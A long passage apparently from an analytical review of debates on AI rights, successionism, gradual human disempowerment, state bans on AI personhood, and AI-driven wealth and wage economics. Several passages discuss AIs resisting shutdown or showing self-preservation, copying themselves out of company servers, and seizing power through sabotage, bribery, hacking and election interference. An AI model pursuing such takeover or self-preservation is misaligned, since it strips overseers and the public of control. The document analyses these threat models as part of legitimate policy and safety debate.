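One commenter on Kulveit's essay called it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The commenter said that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, whose supporters can also see themselves as heroes, and thought it would have been better to publish the general theory, the rebuttal of successionism and the psychological explanation separately. Another commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity are dangerous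 and that it is useful to know how someone comes to think that way.

Kulveit replied that readers find the theory hard to follow without a case study, but conceded that he could have used several. He had also said at the start that he would not address whether the ideas were true, and he put some brief counter-arguments in an appendix. The first reader's objection is still right about coexistence. Even if Barnett found his views comforting, that would not show whether trade between humans and AIs would keep the peace.

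### Low birth rates and uploading

Humanity could also end without anyone being killed or impoverished. In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes several kinds of extinction that help describe such cases. Demographic extinction happens when the population falls to zero. Terminal extinction also requires that the species never return, so it would not have happened if AIs later recreated humans from stored DNA. Final extinction further requires that the species leave no successors. Phyletic extinction occurs when one species evolves into another, and normative extinction when our descendants lose something essential to being human.

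| What happens | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Births dwindle to nothing and AIs carry on | Yes | No, if the AIs count as successors |
| Everyone uploads and no human bodies remain | Yes | No, if the uploads count as successors |
| People merge with machines over many generations | Yes, once nobody belongs to the old species | No, if their descendants count as successors |
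| AIs kill everyone and carry on | Yes | No, if the AIs count as successors |
| Humans and AIs all perish | Yes | Yes |

A successionist who promises that "humanity" will continue may be promising only to avoid final extinction. As the table shows, that promise is weak, because it would be kept even if AIs killed everyone and survived. Torres's categories depend on what remains afterwards. Barnett, Salib and Goldstein all object to killing, but that objection concerns how the change happens, so it doesn't settle what they should think if the species ends peacefully.

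Low birth rates would take a long time to cause human extinction. If each generation were half the size of the one before, which is roughly what happens when women have one child each on average, a population of 10 billion would take 34 generations, or about a thousand years, to fall below one person. Nearly everyone would also have to keep having few children. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to a community that grew by half in each generation and whose children kept its customs. After ten generations, that community would number about 580 million, while the rest of humanity would have shrunk to about 10 million. After seventeen generations, the world would again have nearly 10 billion people.

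Shiller wants humanity to dwindle away but would leave everyone free to have children. Both could happen only if every community went along with the plan, generation after generation. One of Kulveit's readers guessed that most people would reject such a future, even if human intelligence had reached its limit, because they wouldn't want their family lines to die out while AIs prospered.

Whether uploading would lead to human extinction depends largely on the procedure. If a scan copies a mind and leaves the brain unharmed, the human lives on alongside the upload. The species would then end only if people stopped having children, so this is another case of falling births. If the scan destroys the brain, the body dies at once, and if everyone were uploaded this way, no biological humans would be left. Philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person or a copy who remembers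 being them. Someone who thinks it is a copy will see universal uploading as mass suicide, while someone who thinks the person survives may see it as a change of body.

Barnett seems more open to these endings than Salib and Goldstein, whose stated aim is human survival. He has described his outlook as impartially utilitarian, counting the value that AIs might create as well as what humans create. That gives him strong reasons to protect people who are alive, but no obvious reason to insist that the species continue if its members freely chose otherwise. How freely they chose would matter a good deal. If wealthy AIs outbid families for land and housing, couples might have fewer children than they wanted, and the decline would be lawful and nonviolent but not entirely voluntary.

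## What political power would humans lose?

Giving AIs private law rights would not by itself give them a vote or a seat in government. Humans could still lose political power if lawmakers later granted AIs political rights, or if humans kept every vote and office while AIs came to make the decisions that matter. The most developed argument that humans will lose power is that, whether or not AIs have rights, governments will stop serving their citizens once they no longer need them.

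### Formal and effective power

Formal power is the legal authority to vote, hold office, and make and enforce laws. Effective power belongs to whoever makes the decisions that shape what happens. Someone can hold formal power but have almost no effective power. Every Act of the British Parliament still needs the monarch's approval, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which offers a way to judge how much effective power a population has. Voters set goals when they choose a government. To achieve those goals, they must also be able to find out what the government is doing, decide whether it should change course, and make it do so. They can lose any of these abilities while keeping the vote, though some losses matter more than others. For example, a town council that doesn't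 understand the software running its water supply may still decide whether the town gets a new reservoir.

### Should AIs have political rights?

Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should have political rights. They ask only whether such rights would make humans safer, which depends on what politics is for.

On one model, politics divides money between groups, so giving AIs the vote would commit the government to spending part of its budget on them. If AI voters secured $20 billion of a $100 billion budget, humans would have $20 billion less. Humans would have a reason to take back whatever AIs gained, as they would with a right against shutdown, so on this model votes for AIs would do little to keep the peace.

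On the other model, political rights would make an AI's other rights more secure, because politics settles the rules that property and contract depend on. An AI with a bank account but no vote couldn't vote against a legislature that decided to tax away nearly everything it earned. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who has debated AI rights with Barnett, makes the related point that governments sometimes seize property, especially from unsympathetic owners, and that misaligned AIs could be very unsympathetic.

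But noncitizens and foreign companies, which Salib and Goldstein use as a precedent, keep their property without full political rights. Few governments tax either group so heavily that its contracts and property become worthless, because that would destroy the gains from trading with it. Salib and Goldstein therefore make "no strong prediction" either way.

The comparison with noncitizens and foreign companies is weaker for superintelligent AIs. Those groups own a modest part of most countries' wealth, and many have a home government that could retaliate on their behalf. Domestic corporations may be a closer match. They have private law rights, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the US Supreme Court also let them spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024) argues that corporate rights are the best analogy for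 robot rights, and that their main effect has been to weaken workers, consumers and voters. This leaves out what corporations have done for prosperity, but their history shows that an artificial person can start with the right to make contracts and later gain political rights.

Barnett accepts that humans would lose much of their relative decision-making authority, but argues that this loss can be harmless. He compares it to immigration, which reduces natives' share of votes, wealth and cultural influence yet can leave them better off through trade. However, most democracies admit immigrants gradually and can change the rate. Humans would need a similar power over the number of AI voters, since anyone could otherwise win an election by copying AIs that would vote their way.

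### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Humans could lose political power even if they kept all the votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. This dependence is most visible in elections, but governments also need people to pay taxes, work in the economy and the civil service, and staff the police and army.

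Each kind of dependence gives people some influence. A government that lives on income tax has reason to keep its people educated and productive. Officials can use their judgement when a rule would produce a cruel result. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper traces public schooling and wider political rights partly to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated troops. Autocrats also need such workers and troops. Kulveit and colleagues think investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

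AI could gradually end the state's dependence on its people. If AIs did most of the work, taxes on their output would fund the state, and educating people would bring in little extra revenue. Automated police and weapons would not refuse orders out of conscience. With good enough surveillance, a government could predict protests and stop them before they began, so people could no longer threaten revolt.

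Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that AIs would plot to bring this about. Governments would have their own reasons to adopt AI, starting with fear that rival states would do so first. AI administrators would also be cheaper and faster than human ones and, if properly controlled, would not take bribes or build personal followings.

In the milder version of this future, crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. In the severe version, the state would pursue its own survival and treat human involvement as a source of error or a security risk, and citizens would lose their freedom as well as their influence.

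The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. They tend to be less responsive to citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Political scientists still disagree about how much oil itself weakens democracy. Norway has remained democratic as a major oil producer, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their labour. No country has run without human workers, officials and soldiers, so history can support only the first part of the argument.

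This argument applies whether or not AIs have rights. If companies owned all the AIs, the state could fund itself by taxing those companies. Legal coexistence might still make the problem worse, because its supporters propose to tax AI wealth and share it among humans. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on such payments depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The payments could therefore protect people's incomes but weaken their political position.

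Among other measures, they suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting what AIs may own, which conflicts directly with the coexistence proposals. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind countries that didn't.

### Aligned to whom?

In his reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who researches AI and the concentration of power, doubts that handing decisions to AIs is bad in itself. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AIs could do better at getting people what they want. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He also suggests that politicians who relied on such AIs for advice could have more effective power, just as a patient with a good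 doctor has more control over her health.

Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence once governments no longer need their labour. But he can't see how the people at the top would lose theirs if their AIs were aligned. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people run them. Those people could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He expects power to pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, so the figure indicates little more than which outcomes he thinks are more likely.

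Kulveit answered that "aligned" doesn't specify whom the AIs would be aligned to. If the US government's AIs served the government as an institution, he argued, they could run it while humans merely approved their decisions. If they served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would resist. He also disputed the idea that a few dozen people control a modern state, since the person nominally in charge is often more like the state's servant. For example, Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides what the taxes are or how the money is spent.

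Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice that the AIs were slipping from their control and change the AIs' goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's stated purposes, such as protecting its people. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. A ruler might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would feel pressure to make the same bargain.

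The British monarchy also supports Kulveit's argument less than it seems to. As one reader pointed out, kings lost their power and became ceremonial partly through open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after another confrontation. People who hold formal power tend to notice when they are losing actual power, and many of them fight to keep it.

Davidson therefore has the better case that some humans would stay in control if their AIs were aligned. But if twelve people ran a dictatorship with loyal AIs, humans would still decide the law, while nearly all of humanity would have lost its political power. Davidson and Kulveit agree that this could happen, and neither thinks the right to vote alone would prevent it.

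### AIs that use and write the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes several roles through which AIs could gain power within the legal system. They become subjects of law in practice when they do things the law regulates, such as copying patented designs, even if no court can yet hold them liable. They become consumers of law when they sign contracts or bring lawsuits, and producers and enforcers of law when they draft, interpret or apply legal rules.

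The coexistence proposals are mainly about AIs as subjects and consumers of law, but AIs have already begun to help produce law without having any rights. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has said it plans to do so nationally, and some US federal judges have used AI for research and drafting. Anthropic's "constitution", which guides how its Claude models behave, lists several of those models among its authors. Humans invited them to contribute and remained free to reject what they wrote.

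Kolt worries that an AI could influence the rules that apply to it. For instance, it might draft lenient cryptocurrency regulations so that it could trade online. Another danger is that there are only a few leading models. If the AI that drafts a law and the AI that advises the judge are versions of the same model, they are likely to share its blind spots, and the court will catch fewer mistakes.

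Humans could also lose the ability to use the law. AIs might change rules faster than people could learn them, or demand precautions that only a machine could take. AI enforcement could punish every minor breach. That would make civil disobedience much harder, and people who wanted to challenge a law in court might face punishment before a judge heard them. Much of this depends on how humans choose to use AI, since a legislature could require short, stable laws and limit automatic enforcement.

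Kolt warns that the rights Salib and Goldstein propose could backfire because AIs, like the corporations that worried Byrnes, might use those rights to shape the law. But he thinks "legal disempowerment," as he calls it, could also happen gradually if AIs had no rights. Officials could still rely on drafts written by AIs that weren't allowed to have bank accounts.

### Does it matter whether AIs break the law?

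Shlegeris told Barnett that AIs might work together to "disempower humanity", and Barnett asked whether he meant something like immigration or something like conquest by a foreign army.

Shlegeris said he was mostly thinking of something like the conquest, and wouldn't normally call the immigration case disempowerment. He imagines AIs sabotaging the company that runs them, then gaining power over humanity by buying weapons, bribing people, hacking or interfering with elections. Many people might die, though he thinks the survivors could plausibly end up better off on average. Almost all his concern is about AIs that take power by breaking laws. He would still be scared if he knew AIs would never break laws. If they also never lied, most of his worries about disempowerment would go away.

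Barnett objected that an AI without rights has almost no lawful way to seek any independence. A prisoner who escapes to live quietly breaks the law just by leaving, and a fourteen-year-old who runs away to earn an honest living is in a similar position. If the law treats an AI as property, even harmless attempts to run its own affairs may look like crimes.

Shlegeris replied that he counts an act as lawbreaking if it would be a crime for a human. By that test, an AI that copied itself out of a company's computers without permission would be breaking the law. But if someone released an AI publicly and set it up with its own resources, and it then started a software consultancy, invested the profits and refused to hand them over, he would not call that lawbreaking. He thinks misaligned AIs should probably be free to do such things, within limits. He admitted that some acts that seem basic to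 self-determination still count as lawbreaking under his test, and said this felt "kind of messed up".

The two both oppose violent takeover and would let some misaligned AIs earn and keep money. They disagree mainly about how likely AIs are to seize power by criminal means. Shlegeris's test doesn't cover the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments stop needing their citizens without anyone breaking the law. The test would also become less useful if AIs helped write the criminal law, because they could legalize the acts he now fears.

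### Rights and the off-switch

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, fears that AI rights would take a more basic power away from humans. In a *Guardian* interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights*, he said that giving rights to the most advanced models would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". He called the demand for AI rights "a huge mistake" and said these models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments.

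His objection applies most directly to a right to life. Salib and Goldstein don't rely on one, but their proposal would let an AI sue for harm to itself, so deleting one could become expensive. Barnett wants AIs to own themselves, which would presumably end a developer's right to switch them off at will.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that Bengio's conclusion doesn't follow. They distinguish permanent deletion from a reversible suspension that stores an AI's weights and current state. They think that even if US law recognised an AI as a natural person with a fundamental right to exist, the law would allow suspension in almost every situation that matters for safety, subject to regular review. Governments already imprison people after a fair hearing, even though prisoners have rights.

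They have a good answer to the claim that giving AIs any rights would rule out an off-switch. But their solution moves the decision to suspend an AI from an owner, who can act at once, to a legal process that takes time and that a capable AI could contest. They suggest that a trusted AI might carry out the safety review. If human officials always followed its advice, they would keep the formal power to suspend AIs but lose much of the effective power. These legal safeguards don't help if an AI is strong enough to prevent its own suspension.

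### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states are trying to rule out AI rights in advance. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AIs legal personhood, declare them not conscious, or do something related (*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*). Four states have passed one: Idaho, North Dakota and Utah between 2022 and 2024 (*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, The Regulatory Review, 2026), and Tennessee, whose governor signed a bill in April 2026 (*News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*, AI Law Wiki, 2026).

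Sponsors of state bills to deny AI personhood rarely talk about humans losing power. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) explains that the Ohio bill is meant to stop people from blaming an AI for what they did with it. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma sponsor, mentioned people who want to marry AI companions, and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes him as saying that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would".

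These measures would block some kinds of replacement more than others. Only California's targets who writes the law, as Utah Public Radio's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports.

| State | Status | Main provision | Kind of replacement it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Signed April 2026 | Excludes AI from legal personhood | Demographic minority status; formal loss of political power |
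| Oklahoma | House passed it 94 to 2 in March 2026 | Bars AI personhood | Demographic minority status; formal loss of political power |
| Ohio | Introduced in the 2025–2026 session | Declares AI nonsentient; bars personhood and AI ownership of property | The same two, and a shrinking share of resources |
| Kentucky | Proposed September 2026 | Denies personhood; stops use of AI as a shield from criminal liability | Demographic minority status; formal loss of political power |
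| California | Proposed December 2026 | Stops the use of AI to write state laws | Effective loss of political power |

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest on property. It would declare AIs nonsentient and bar them from personhood. According to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*, it would also deny them legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners. The other personhood bans would probably make it hard for an AI to own property in its own name. None of the bans would stop companies from getting rich through AIs they own.

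A personhood ban may also leave AIs other ways to gain legal protections. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) says that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely on its own. In practice, the agent would gain a corporation's rights without a legislature calling it a person. Companies have also tried to use free speech law to protect what their chatbots say. In a wrongful-death case, Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive its chatbot's words. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge did not accept the argument. If courts had widely accepted such arguments, political persuasion by AIs could have become harder to regulate.

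Hoel and Aguirre want humans to keep control of every AI system. They divide rights into powers, such as voting and owning property, and protections, such as freedom from torture. They conclude that almost any rights for AIs would start a slide towards human disempowerment. This danger is much easier to see with powers than with protections. A ban on torturing AIs would give AIs no obvious influence over a government, unless the ban made the next right harder to refuse.

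The personhood bans are strongest against formal changes that no state is close to making, such as letting AIs vote. They do little about the loss of effective power that Kulveit and Kolt describe, which can happen even if no AI is a legal person. California's proposal comes closer to addressing that loss, but a ban on AI-written laws would still let legislators ask an AI how to vote.

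## Is a smaller share of a larger economy a loss?

If AIs could own property, which the Ohio bill would forbid, humans would probably own a smaller share of the world's wealth. That wouldn't have to make anyone poorer, because people who own 8 percent of an enormous economy can live far better than ancestors who owned nearly all of a small one. But people would suffer if they lost every means of earning a living or if AIs outbid them for things in fixed supply.

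### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start from the present economy's dependence on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and for more than a century about 60 percent of output has gone to labour. Shops sell coffee because consumers have money to spend, and consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AIs do the work instead, people lose most of that money.

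Kulveit and colleagues describe an economic version of relative disempowerment in which people live comfortably on investments or public payments and growth figures are excellent, while AIs make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might consist of building computers and running calculations that no human understands or has any use for. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer choose what resources are used for.

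Absolute disempowerment could happen even in an economy that looks rich. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might find AI customers more profitable and stop making resource-intensive goods for humans. Prices would rise first, and some necessities might later disappear from the market. Other things, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, could be very cheap, so a person might have plenty of entertainment but be unable to heat their home.

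Kulveit and colleagues add a third route to absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer understand or influence the economy at all. They compare such people to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter, so this is a different problem from poverty. It is absolute disempowerment only if living entirely at someone else's discretion counts as losing the means to meet one's own needs.

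They expect the change to reinforce itself. If students think AI will soon take over an occupation, fewer of them will train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AIs, which is another reason to automate. A government could remove that reason by taxing AI labour, but this would slow growth.

### The aristocrats and the wage earners

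In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett argues that a relative loss can be harmless, citing the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance while many of its members prospered.

Barnett took the comparison from Beren's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which uses the same history as a warning. Humans living off AI labour would resemble an aristocracy supported by a highly productive population, and could become irrelevant as quickly as the aristocracy did. In a comment on the essay, Barnett observed that eighteenth-century aristocrats could in theory have tried to halt the Industrial Revolution to preserve their relative power. If they had succeeded, their great-grandchildren would have kept their rank but would not have had anaesthetics.

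The comparison works best for Britain. French revolutionaries confiscated many noble estates in the 1790s, and Russian landowners lost theirs after 1917. Barnett acknowledges that violence occasionally broke out against aristocrats, but "occasionally" understates what happened in those countries.

Lukas Finnveden, the reader who doubted that AIs would grow rich, sees a different weakness in the comparison with the aristocracy. The classes that overtook the aristocracy did so by earning wages, and he doesn't see how else they could have. AIs would also start with almost nothing, but he thinks they would struggle to earn more than it costs to run them. If developers can build AIs that reliably do what their users intend, most people will use those rather than pay a premium to an independent AI. If developers can't, people can still create vast numbers of AIs with many different motivations,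 and some will work for the bare minimum.

Suppose an AI costs $50 a month to run and its work is worth $2,000 to a customer. At a wage of $500, the AI earns a profit of $450, so starting another copy that offers to work for $400 is also profitable. The undercutting stops only when the wage reaches $50, and the customer keeps the remaining $1,950. Finnveden expects human wages to collapse eventually too, but humans begin with all the wealth.

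Barnett replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with AIs earning subsistence wages. Most freed slaves received little money when slavery ended, yet they gained some independence by working for pay. He also thought AIs might earn more than subsistence for a time. Human wages are well above subsistence because capital is abundant compared with labour, and the first self-employed AIs would enter the same market. In January 2025 he guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4o could have earned $20 a month if it could have sold its labour, which would have covered its hosting and perhaps left a surplus. How fast wages fell would depend on whether new AIs were cheaper to make than ordinary capital. Regulations that made it costly to create AIs could keep their wages high indefinitely.

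This shows that AIs could support themselves, but not that they could overtake humans. An AI that spends everything it earns on computing passes its income to whoever owns the chips and power stations. If those owners are human, humans keep the wealth, and critics have less reason to fear that AIs would acquire it by working. Salib and Goldstein want to deny AIs a right to reproduce for safety's sake. But Barnett's point about regulation implies that limiting the number of copies would protect the wages of existing AIs, and so help them grow rich.

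Some AIs might acquire wealth without earning it. Barnett imagines an AI that serves a billionaire and keeps pursuing the billionaire's goals after the billionaire dies. If it also kept managing the fortune, it would start out independent with far more wealth than most people ever have.

### How a 99 percent share becomes 8 percent

A small fortune can overtake a large one if it grows faster. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth and AIs with 1 percent. Human wealth grows at 5 percent a year and AI wealth at 15 percent, compounded continuously. After *t* years, the human share is 99e^(0.05*t*) / (99e^(0.05*t*) + e^(0.15*t*)).

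| Years | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 99% |
| 20 | 2.7 times | 93% |
| 46 | 10 times | 50% |
| 70 | 33 times | 8% |
| 100 | 148 times | 0.4% |

Hardly anyone would notice a change in the first 20 years. AIs would overtake humans in year 46, and by year 70 the human share would be down to 8 percent. Cutting the AIs' starting share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would only delay the overtaking until year 92. The gap between the growth rates matters much more than the starting shares.

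Humans and AIs may earn the same return on their investments. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that they will, because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers. If humans also saved as much as AIs did, they would keep their 99 percent forever. But people spend much of their income on living expenses, while an AI that wanted only to expand could reinvest nearly everything.

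For most purchases, the second column of the table is the relevant one. If a medicine costs the same after 70 years, people who are 33 times richer can buy 33 times as much of it. Land is different because nobody can make much more of it. If humans and AIs spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, its price rises in step with total wealth, which grows almost 400-fold in this example. Human wealth grows only 33-fold, so humans can afford only about 8 percent of the land, and the average person can afford about a twelfth as much as before. Farms take up nearly half of the world's habitable land today, so feeding everyone from a twelfth of the land would require a very large improvement in farming.

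This result depends heavily on how much land AIs want. If the fraction of their wealth they spent on land were a tenth of the fraction humans spent, perhaps because AIs preferred to build in space, humans could afford 47 percent of the land. People who already owned land could also refuse to sell, and they would gain from the rising price, though their tenants would not. The owners might still face a property tax based on what AIs were willing to pay.

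### Would AIs hire people?

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might hire people even after surpassing them at every task. Their argument is based on comparative advantage, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would.

Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Betty is slower.

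Unlike Alice, an AI won't run short of time, because it can copy itself. It is more likely to run short of chips or energy. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it always has a valuable use for another hour of chip time. It would therefore do better to hire a person to maintain its server racks than to spend that hour controlling a robot that does the job.

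The argument therefore holds only if the AI is short of a resource that human workers hardly use, and only if it always has a much better use for more of that resource. Chips can meet both conditions, but energy fails the first.

Suppose an hour of server maintenance takes a robot one hour of chip time and half a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A person doing the same job needs no chips but uses two kilowatt-hours of energy, counting food and heating.

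| What is scarce | Value of an hour of chip time | Value of a kilowatt-hour | Cost of using the robot | Cost of the person's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $50 | $0.10 | $50.05 | $0.20 |
| Energy | $0 | $100 | $50 | $200 |

When chips are scarce, any wage between 20 cents and $50.05 leaves both sides better off, provided the person's other needs cost little. When energy is scarce, keeping the person alive costs more than running the robot. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

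Chips are scarce now. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, Patel noted that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips were better and the world had far more computing power. The H100 could do more valuable work because the models running on it were more capable. But factories can make more chips, and AIs would have every reason to build those factories. The shortage might then shift to the energy and land that humans also need. Comparative advantage could last a long time, as Salib and Goldstein say, but the condition under which they say it would fail becomes more likely as the AI economy grows.

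Companies might also choose not to hire people even if human labour were almost free. Patel suggested that future companies might organise production around AIs that think thousands of times faster than humans and communicate in forms humans can't read. Trammell agreed that a person doing one step in such a process might slow production or spoil the finished product. The AI might then do that step itself.

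Salib and Goldstein add that people could still trade with one another. If AI labour were expensive, most people couldn't afford it for everyday jobs and would hire other humans, as they do now. AI labour could be expensive even if AIs earned only subsistence wages, as Finnveden claims they would. If chips are scarce, an AI's labour is expensive because its computing is expensive, and most of the price goes to the owner of the chips.

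### What economic models predict for wages

Economists often measure the labour share, which is the fraction of all income that people receive as wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. If humans owned all the robots, the labour share could fall to zero while humans still received all the income. We can therefore use models of the labour share to judge whether people could live by working, but we need to know who owns the capital before we can say how rich humans would be.

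The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) examines what would happen if machines could do essentially all work. In the simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and output is *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *K* is the stock of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and *A* and *B* are the output of each machine and each worker. The labour share is *BL* / (*AK* + *BL*). Suppose workers produce 60 units and machines 40. If the number of machines grows 100-fold, workers still produce 60 units and earn the same wage, but their share falls from 60 percent to 1.5 percent.

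If machines are imperfect substitutes for people, each extra machine makes human work slightly more valuable. If the number and skills of workers stay fixed, wages grow in proportion to *Y*^(1−ρ), where *Y* is output and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when machines are better substitutes. If ρ is 0.5 and output grows a hundredfold, workers earn ten times as much, even though labour's share of income falls to a tenth of what it was, say from 60 percent to 6 percent.

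Trammell and Korinek find that limited natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. The table gives their long-run results for economies that have automated production, assuming that new technology mainly improves machines.

| Can machines replace workers perfectly? | Do limited natural resources hold back growth? | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Falls towards zero | Rise very rapidly |
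| Yes | No | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| No | Yes | Falls towards zero | May rise or fall |
| Yes | Yes | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |

In the third case, wages rise only if ρ is smaller than the share of income that goes to everything except natural resources. Less than 5 percent of income now goes to natural resources, so if that stayed true, wages would still rise unless machines were almost perfect substitutes.

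Robots can also lower wages by attracting investment away from the tools people work with. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot-only sector competes for capital with a sector in which humans use equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, wages will fall unless the productivity of human labour grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely each case is. They are confident about the labour share but very uncertain about wages, which could make people many times richer or leave them with only their property to live on. They describe an exception in which the labour share holds steady because machines can build machines but consumer goods still need human work. They set it aside because it requires a very particular balance between the two.

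The labour share might also hold up if customers insist on human workers. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* calls the goods such workers provide "human-intrinsic" and gives the example of a concert, where the audience pays partly for a human performer. Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks this could apply to many ordinary jobs. Even if an AI did nearly all of a doctor's work, patients might still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis.

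Imas and his colleagues ran an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, people offered much more for it if a human had made it. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print fell a lot, while bids for the AI-made one stayed the same. Imas takes this to mean that buyers value a connection with the artist. The result also suggests that people pay less for human work once it stops feeling personal. Imas says economists need far more data before they can predict how large this part of the economy will be.

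Trammell expects the human share to be small. He says a Mongolian economist in the distant past might have predicted that people with plenty of horses, yurts and yogurt would spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Patel added that money would flow out of the human economy, since people would buy goods made by machines that have no desire for coffee from a human barista. If AIs come to own most of the wealth, their tastes will matter more than ours, and Imas sees no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans.

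### Living on capital or public payments

Barnett expects people to have several means of support, including investments, welfare, charity, help from relatives and jobs that customers want a human to do. In the 5 percent example, humanity as a whole could live on its investments, but most people own very little.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half of the country holds about half of its wealth in housing. An ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy, and most of its value doesn't come from land that robots might want. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

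Trammell and Patel argue that once capital no longer needs labour, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs. Among them, those who save most and invest for the highest long-run returns will grow richer than the rest. The essay is mainly about human owners, but Patel applied the same reasoning to AIs in the interview. He argued that the AIs and companies most inclined to accumulate wealth will come to own more than the others, whatever their makers intended. This somewhat supports the assumption that AI wealth would grow faster than human wealth.

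Kulveit, commenting on the essay, said that AIs rather than the heirs of today's rich would probably end up with the capital, and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. Rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and AIs would know sooner than people which to buy. Investors could avoid choosing by holding a little of everything, but only if the new companies sold shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

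As AIs grew richer, they could support humans with a smaller share of their wealth. In the worked example, transferring 1 percent of AI wealth to humans would make humans about 11 percent richer in year 70 and would more than triple their wealth in year 100. If humans could still impose a small tax on AIs, it could therefore keep everyone comfortable.

Trammell and Patel think democracies would find redistribution easier in one respect, since they would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to reward hard work. But taxes would be harder to collect, because investors can move capital abroad by putting all new investment in a country with lower taxes. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to hold twice as much of an investor's capital as the high-tax one, but at 100 percent it takes less than a year. Owners might also move production to international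 waters or outer space. Land can't move, but a tax on natural resources could raise only about 5 percent of income, because nobody would want to own a resource taxed at more than it earned.

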